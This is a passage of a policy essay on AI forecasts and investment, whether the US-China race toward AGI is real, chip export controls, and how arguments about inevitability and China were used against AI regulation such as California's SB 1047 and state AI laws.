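| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
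| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also relays a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections. Even if demand for AI is strong, some companies may miss their targets.

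*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tally by the same organization, AI Forecast Ledger, found that only one of five well-known predictions had come true by August 2026. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This seems to contradict Todd, but the tally is a small sample of the most publicized forecasts, many of them from company leaders, whom Todd also found slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) similarly found that progress on measurable forecasts had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

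Company leaders may have come closest because they know more about AI than outsiders do. But they also decide how much to spend on AI projects, which helps them predict that those projects will go ahead. Todd's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Revenue helps show whether demand for AI is real, because funding a data centre does not make customers want what it produces. Meta renamed itself after the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, and lost tens of billions of dollars on it without attracting many users. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, so it did not come mainly from selling AI far below cost.

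Some demand does depend on expectations, though. Some companies buy AI because they fear that competitors will get ahead with it, and some start-ups pay for it with investors' money. AI companies also buy from one another. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited demand for AI with much of the 82% rise in Google's cloud revenue, but Anthropic buys computing from Google, so adding the two companies' revenue counts some of the same demand twice.

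The spending also contributed to AI's progress, since more computing was one of the main reasons that models improved. Companies would have bought much less computing if they had expected little from AI, so belief in AI probably brought its abilities forward by years. This was possible only because larger models did work better. The optimists were right about that, and it would have been true whether or not they believed it.

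Fear of rivals probably matters less to whether companies invest in AI than it once did. When OpenAI's founders were worrying about Google in 2015, there was little revenue to show that AGI would pay, and fear of a rival could determine whether to invest at all. Companies now have customers, which would give them a reason to build even without rivals. That demand justifies some investment, but not necessarily $740 billion a year. Companies that fear losing their place build before they know how much demand there will be, while a company with no rivals could expand as demand grew.

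Investors became less confident about AI in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

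Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling too. If investors refused to finance new data centres, AI would improve more slowly and their doubts would look justified. Microsoft and Amazon could keep building for some time with profits from their other businesses. The loss of confidence would affect Anthropic much sooner because it has few other sources of income.

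## How far the race between the United States and China is real

Many Americans who want AI to develop more slowly think China makes this impossible. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is about another country's intentions, and Thompson says many of the people who rely on it begin by admitting they are not China experts.

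Whether the race is real depends on what the United States and China are racing towards. They could compete fiercely to sell AI, or to equip their armed forces with it, while only the United States tried to reach AGI as fast as possible. In that case, American companies would be racing one another to AGI while telling the public that they were racing China.

### How the idea spread in Washington

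In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *AGI*, a set of slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), quotes a line about building China's "first-mover advantage". The plan also set a less dramatic economic target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation, traces American fears of losing the race back to this plan. It also repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

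In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It extended the restrictions in 2023.

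ChatGPT persuaded some officials that AGI might be close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest argument for racing to it in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. Its main steps were these:

1. AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".
2. AI systems will then do AI research themselves, and progress will become so fast that a lead of a few months could be decisive.
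3. Superintelligence will make older armed forces obsolete, including their nuclear deterrents.
4. China will be a formidable competitor once its leaders recognise what AGI means.
5. The United States should therefore build computing and power plants on a trillion-dollar scale and protect its lead. When it is clearly winning, it can offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

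Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country well ahead could use some of its lead for safety research. Rendall and colleagues object, as Katzke and Futerman did, that this could provoke a Chinese attack or help a dictator at home. The argument also depends on the winner choosing to slow down. A government that believes step 2 will find that difficult, since it thinks a few months could decide everything.

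In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's almost 800-page report mentioned AGI only where it recommended the American program, and gave no evidence of a Chinese one.

Two months later, on the day President Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. American technology shares soon fell sharply, and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis suggesting that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends. It also says that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress in AI, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they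 are in a close race may take dangerous risks.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the plan compares the contest to the space race. That race had an obvious finish, the Moon landing, but AI has no equivalent. The goal had also changed since the Biden administration. Its officials mostly wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, whereas David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Both administrations said they were in a race with China, but a government that wants to deny China AGI should withhold chips, while one that wants market share has a reason to sell them.

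### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that distinguished AI races from race narratives, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the US-China race for global dominance began as a "fiction" and largely remains one. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

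He argues that China's government has not been acting on the belief that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He finds that belief plausible himself, and he does not claim that AGI is impossible. He also worries about what happens when governments have very different ideas of what AI can do, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed about how destructive the bombs were.

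In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. They describe a race to AGI between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

Transformer gives the most detailed evidence about official aims:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about using AI throughout the economy, much as the Internet+ initiative of 2015 was about using the internet.
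- The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need.
- China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.
- Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

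The investigation is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh. Its author, Yi-Ling Liu, based much of it on a paper she wrote with him, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, is Transformer's main funder and funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The article discloses these connections. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research organisations that Liu describes as influential in the Biden administration's China policy, so the funding does not obviously favour her conclusion. But much of the case that the race is a fiction comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, his co-authors and people who cite him.

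Other specialists support the claim about official policy. Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and instead want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly reports that officials focus on uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

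The evidence in the list varies in strength. A plan for spreading AI through the economy might leave out AGI even if another department were working on it, and a government with a secret programme would not announce it. The lack of centralised computing is better evidence, because large data centres are hard to hide. The spending comparison is weaker, because Chinese companies have less money and cannot freely buy the best chips, so their low spending may reflect these limits more than their goals.

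The case also tends to compare the Chinese government with American companies. In the United States, private companies are pursuing AGI while the Trump administration talks mainly about exports and adoption. If the United States counts as racing because of OpenAI and Anthropic, then whether China is racing depends on its companies too.

### What Chinese companies say they want

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has the same goal.

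DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026, and a purported transcript later circulated. The Low Down, which published parts of it, says Liang discussed a path to AGI, Huawei's chips and the computing gap with the United States. Fortune (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified the document, but a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang repeatedly said at the meeting that he remained committed to AGI. He also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the funding round, roughly 40% of the $7 billion it raised. With that much control, he can pursue AGI without waiting for the state to make it a goal, though the state could still stop him. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes Liang as unusual among China's technology leaders, so his aims may not be typical.

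Chinese companies have also become more open about wanting AI that improves itself. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

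Chinese and American scientists may also mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect it to develop through robots and contact with the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine software rapidly improving itself. These views match each country's strengths, since China has a large robotics industry and the United States has more chips. A company that needs millions of robots to reach AGI is in a slower race than one that expects to reach it with software alone.

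Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Thompson also interviewed, thinks Chinese companies care more about AGI than most experts believe, and calls himself an outlier. He says they see themselves as "fast followers" that can let American companies solve the hard safety and security problems and then build on that work. If he is right, they are competing for AGI without necessarily trying to reach it first, and some of their speed comes from American progress.

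### How far behind China is

By one measure, the gap between the United States and China is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The comparison leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released. Open models also lag further in some abilities, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

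The gap in computing is much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, which implies well over a million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

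Evidence from one site could be misleading, but estimates of chip production also suggest that the United States is well ahead. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites Institute for Progress estimates that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's to 62,000 to 160,000, about 1–2% of the American figure.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI explains why this will be hard to change. AI chips need very fast memory close to the processor. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 200 to 1. By 2028 Huawei should have much more memory, which reduces the first ratio to 11, but better Nvidia designs raise the second to 9, so Nvidia would still be ahead by about 100 to 1. These figures cover only what Huawei can make. Chinese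 companies also rent computers abroad, own older American chips and smuggle in newer ones.

Chinese companies stay close with so little computing partly by using it efficiently. Chan explains that many of their models activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and store numbers less precisely to save memory. The companies also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Chan thinks distillation should be stopped, but that it explains only part of China's progress, since American researchers recognise much of the Chinese work as original.

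A competitor can also learn a great deal from knowing that something works. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without saying how it had built it. But the release proved that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that going faster may speed up competitors too, instead of leaving them behind. They admit that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends more on factories and long experience than on ideas.

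The two gaps suggest different answers to how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies might match them within a few months. Overtaking them would probably take longer, because Chinese companies would then have to find the next advance themselves, with far fewer chips for experiments and nobody ahead to copy. Slowing down might therefore use up most of the American lead without soon putting China far ahead. This is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

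### Military rivalry and a small chance of disaster

The two countries' armed forces do compete over AI. Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems. He said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". This fits the definition of a race, because he accepts less care for the sake of speed.

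Details about the Chinese side are harder to find. *Opposing Data Centers*, a strongly partisan newsletter article, says that China's armed forces have made "intelligentized warfare" the third phase of their modernisation, and that private companies won most of the 2025 contracts to build military tools using DeepSeek's models. Such tools would give the United States a reason to improve its defences, but they would not show that China was trying to build AGI, because analysing intelligence and simulating battles don't require it.

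Some people think the United States should hurry even if China probably isn't racing to AGI. In Thompson's article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recounts Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear defences and leave the United States permanently subservient. Even a small chance of such a great loss could justify a large effort to prevent it. The Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

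The strength of this argument depends on three probabilities. Suppose that if the United States slows down, there is a 20% chance that China races to superintelligence, a 25% chance that it gets there first if it races, and a 20% chance that it dominates the world if it gets there first. The chance of Chinese domination is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%. If Chinese domination and catastrophe are equally bad, an American race would be worthwhile only if it added less than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, even if it completely removed the danger of Chinese domination. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60%, 50% and 100% gets a 30% chance of Chinese domination, and could accept a far more dangerous race.

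Sheehan disputes the third probability. He agrees that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and says nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the United States and Russia, are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. They also think, as *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues, that a lead would last only if the leader conquered or disabled its rival. People who want to win the race should therefore explain what they would do to China after winning.

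The same reasoning supports caution about AI itself. Rendall and colleagues say that even people who think warnings that AI could escape human control are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

### What China changed in response

China's reaction to American pressure is clearest in its chip industry. Chan identifies two sets of US measures that pushed it to move faster. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The Biden administration then introduced controls in October 2022 and 2023, which Chan says "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain.

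Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese companies had 41% of that market, about half of it from Huawei. Chinese chipmakers plan to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML is barred from selling to China, though commercial use is probably still years away. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like". It was under way when another commission urged the United States to start a Manhattan Project for AGI, three years after the 2021 commission had recommended tighter controls.

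But China had wanted its own chips long before the controls. The next table is a rough judgement of how much American pressure contributed to each step.

| When | What China did | Likely effect of US pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000 | Founded Hua Hong and SMIC, now its two largest contract chipmakers | None |
| 2014 | Set a goal of leading in all main parts of the chip industry by 2030 | Little |
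| 2017 | Set a goal of leading in AI by 2030 | Little |
| From 2022 | Built a national network of computing centres | Little |
| 2023–2025 | Greatly increased its use of Chinese AI chips | Large |
| 2025 | Launched the AI+ Initiative | Little |
| March 2026 | Called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the chip controls | Large |
| April 2026 | Blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI company founded in China | Uncertain |

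The East Data, West Computing network was already under way before the controls of October 2022. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2025) reports that China had 633 large data centres by 2023. AI+ also continues an older policy. Sheehan told Transformer that it closely matches how Chinese leaders imagined AI six years earlier. The motive for the Manus decision is less clear. Zhang (2026) describes it as one of several moves by both countries before the presidents met in May, so Beijing may have been bargaining, protecting a valuable company, or both.

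The market share figures overstate how much China's own efforts achieved, because when a government bans the leading supplier, the remaining suppliers' share rises even if they make no more chips than before. Production figures are better evidence of extra effort. Still, the controls gave companies that didn't want Chinese chips a reason to make them work. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to go on preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented. Without the controls, these developers would probably have bought more from Nvidia, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to help it improve. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them.

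### Whether the prophecy has fulfilled itself

In chips, American fears of China have been partly self-fulfilling. Officials restricted exports because they expected China to become a dangerous competitor in advanced computing, and the restrictions made China try harder to become one. But China would still have pursued the goal it set in 2014, so the restrictions affected its speed and priorities more than its direction. They did this by hurting Chinese companies that depended on American chips, so talk of a race mattered mainly because it led to the restrictions.

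The controls have also slowed China down. Chan thinks they held back its AI development in the short term but may speed up its chip industry in the long term. Even if China wants to race, it is less threatening if it can't, so the controls might give the United States room to pace its own development. That benefit depends on using the time for safety, as Aschenbrenner said he wanted, and it shrinks as China's chip factories improve.

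Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia and Sacks, argue for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to resume sales of the company's H20 chips in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December the administration decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 too, under conditions. The American think tank CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. Both sides may be right, because selling chips strengthens Chinese AI companies now but might slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers.

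These sales are a limited test of whether China relaxes when the pressure eases, and so far it has not. The five-year plan that called for extraordinary measures came out in March 2026, after the change on H200s, and in April DeepSeek released its V4 model as part of a push for AI that relies on Chinese chips. One explanation is that China would have continued regardless. Another is that its leaders learned from the controls not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, as it had already done with the H20. If so, lifting the controls would not be enough to undo their effect. After only a few months, it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

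Chinese policy on AGI has changed much less. AI+ left AGI out, and the 2026 plan mentioned it only in passing. If American talk had provoked a national race, the government would probably have made AGI a priority after *Situational Awareness* and the commission's report in 2024. AI+ and the 2026 plan do not rule out a secret decision to do so, but so far the prediction of a state-led Chinese race to AGI has mostly affected Americans, who have invested more and worried more about losing. Similarly, fear of a missile gap led the United States to build missiles that the Soviet Union did not yet have.

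American talk of a race may still influence who wins arguments inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. This is one person's account, and later events suggest otherwise. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, and the two presidents discussed joint guardrails that month. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expressed the journal's view, not a change in policy. Still, it shows that an official Chinese publication could treat loss of control as a serious danger despite the American rhetoric.

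If China's government does begin racing to AGI, American rhetoric will be only one possible cause. Chinese leaders can see what AI achieved in 2026, including mathematical proofs, and their own companies increasingly tell them that AGI is within reach. They might start a crash programme for those reasons even without American talk of a race.

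## How claims of inevitability narrow the choices open to governments

Fear of losing to China also affects what American politicians are willing to do at home. According to Transformer, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". Companies and investors have since used the same argument against rules for AI models.

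A government that accepts claims that AI is inevitable may decide that regulation is useless, or that it would let a rival win. It may stop asking whether anyone should build a system and ask only how people should adapt to it. Or it may wait while businesses and the public come to depend on AI and control becomes harder.

### Futility and jeopardy

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three kinds. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, describes them roughly like this:

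- **Futility:** the reform will not make a dent in the problem.
- **Jeopardy:** the reform will endanger something valuable that people already have.
- **Perversity:** the reform will make the problem worse.

Hirschman thought people made these arguments far more often than the facts justified, though he did not think the arguments were always false. Sunstein suspects wishful thinking, since people who dislike a reform will be glad to hear that it would fail. He recommends checking each claim against evidence.

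In debates about AI, the futility and jeopardy arguments against regulation usually appear together. The futility argument is that a law in one country won't matter because somebody will build advanced AI anyway. The jeopardy argument is that the law is dangerous because it would slow that country's own companies. Since a law with no effect could not make anyone lose the lead, the two arguments are consistent only if the law can change who builds advanced AI first but not whether it is built.

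The combined argument works only if rivals carry on regardless, the law slows domestic companies enough to matter, and falling behind does more harm than the law prevents. Sunstein mentions a similar argument about climate change, that one nation cutting its emissions does no good. That argument is more convincing coming from a small country than a large one, and the United States has far more AI computing power than China.

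How much a law slows companies depends on what it requires, which people who say that regulation would lose the race seldom specify. Suppose a country's companies lead by 13 weeks and each release four models a year, and a law makes them test each model for two weeks before release. If they can train the next model while testing the last one, every release comes two weeks late and the lead settles at 11 weeks. If they have to finish testing before starting on the next model, they lose eight weeks a year and the lead disappears in under two years. A law that only made companies publish their safety plans would hardly delay them.

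### The campaign against SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled.

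Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, campaigned hard against California's SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, made a futility argument, predicting that liability would "drive AI development underground or offshore". He also made a jeopardy argument, that adversaries were not slowing down and the bill amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported at the time that the firm's campaign website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

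The firm, often called a16z, argued in a letter to Wiener that Chinese companies were catching up, which made it "the worst time" to burden American ones (a16z, 2024). It also called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", since existing laws forbid making biological weapons or launching large cyberattacks.

Other opponents made similar arguments. The National Venture Capital Association warned of damage to "America's global leadership in AI" in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China. The AI Alliance made a perversity argument in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, saying the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security". Elon Musk, whose company was building large models,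 supported the bill.

The prediction that developers would leave is central to the case against the bill, and a16z offered some evidence for it. Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its rules. But withholding a product from customers is different from moving a laboratory, and if a company moved from California to Texas, California would lose jobs but the United States would keep its lead. Wiener maintained that the bill would also cover developers outside the state, which would have removed the reason to move, but a16z argued that California had no power to do this.

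Opponents also exaggerated what the bill required. Midha said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for certain dangerous purposes. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty, and that legislators later weakened this to reasonable care. This matters because the jeopardy argument depends on how heavy the burden is.

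Some objections to the bill had nothing to do with a race with China. House Science Committee Democrats wrote that the standards and tests needed to carry it out were "significantly underdeveloped", which is a good reason to worry about a law that holds companies to such standards.

The race argument did not persuade most state legislators, who passed the bill overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Michigan Public connects his decision with Silicon Valley's place in the global AI race, but *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China or any other rival. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He argued that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", an argument closer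 to perversity than to jeopardy.

Newsom also rejected the futility argument, disagreeing with people who thought there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Still, he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. Nancy Pelosi and other members of the state's congressional delegation had also urged him to veto the bill. The campaign may have influenced him in ways his message does not show, so the veto is weak evidence that claims about a race defeated the bill.

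### From whether to build to how to adapt

Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and proposed punishing people who misuse AI instead. OpenAI accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and biased hiring, and suggested that they help build data centres. Under either proposal, a state would deal with AI's effects but have little say over the models companies build. Newsom, too, wrote that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which treats the pace of AI as something for governments to match rather than change.

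Bareis and Katzenbach found that national policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany also all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. They argue that such language locks governments in, because investments need returns and officials have to fulfil their promises. Van Lente found a similar pattern among engineers, whose promises turned into requirements. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that current "common sense" makes AI's path look inevitable and necessary for American dominance, and describes a growing reluctance to regulate in both the European Union and the United States.

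Governments can have good reasons to regulate how people use a technology. The same model can summarize a letter or help to write a fraudulent one, and a law against fraud applies wherever the model came from. A person who doubts that AI could escape human control may favour such laws without believing that AI is inevitable. Regulating use fails mainly for dangers that arise before anyone uses a model, such as the theft of its weights or a loss of control during testing.

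SB 1047 also assumed that companies would build larger models, and set conditions for doing so. American politicians who wanted to discuss whether to slow AI development had few prominent allies until company heads called for pacing in September 2026. That month, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI development. But the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections dealt with AI's effect on electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

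### The cost of waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The second half of the dilemma resembles Hughes's idea of technological momentum. Belief in inevitability makes the dilemma worse, because officials who think control is futile won't attempt it while it is still easy.

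Legislating early has drawbacks too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new technologies provoke "wonder, then fear, then legislation", and that the resulting laws are brittle and protect established companies. It recommends relying on the general principles of the common law, which judges can apply to inventions that nobody foresaw. The fight over SB 1047 gives this argument some support. By a16z's count, at least three models already exceeded one of the bill's computing thresholds, up from none 16 months earlier, so a rule meant for a few giant companies could soon have covered many smaller ones.

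A regulator could solve that problem by updating the threshold, and the version of the bill that a16z criticized would have let a new state agency do so from 2027. But a16z objected to this too, because the bill put no limits on the agency's discretion. The firm could have asked for limits and still supported a threshold that changed with the technology. The common law has a different weakness. Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which works for a faulty product that injures a few people but not for a disaster that nobody survives.

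Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. For AI, this favours rules that give governments information early, such as a duty to report accidents, because they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small and help officials act if it doesn't. A long ban on regulation, by contrast, prevents governments from responding to what they learn.

### The push to block state AI laws

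In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, after members of both parties and Republican governors objected for reasons including child safety and states' rights.

Opponents of state laws had cited the race with China in this fight too. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about protecting the country's lead. The group's chief executive, quoted in Transformer, warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

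The attempts to override state laws continued after the Senate vote:

| When | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress tried to revive the ban | Congress did not pass it |
| December 2025 | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband money | States kept passing AI laws |
| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
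| April 2026 | The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law | Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled |
| June 2026 | A Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override some state laws for three years | Its Democratic sponsor now wants stronger state laws to survive |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can already override laws like Colorado's | No court has ruled on the theory |

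Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covers the November attempt, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of the rest. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued throughout that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order alone can't do so. Under the Constitution, state law is overridden by federal statutes, treaties, and regulations that Congress has authorized, but not by a president's instructions to federal agencies.

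Colorado is the clearest case of a state giving way. Its 2024 law would have required companies to assess and manage the risk that AI would discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The replacement mostly requires companies to tell people when AI is involved, explain decisions that go against them, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But the arguments against the old law did not depend on claims about AI's inevitability or about China. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and industry had complained about its burdens since it passed.

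A company can also dislike having 50 sets of state rules without fearing China, because they are expensive to follow. That is an argument for one national standard, but Congress has not written one. OpenAI asked for federal rules instead of California's in August 2024. More than two years later, a state that had taken that advice would still have no comprehensive federal law to rely on.

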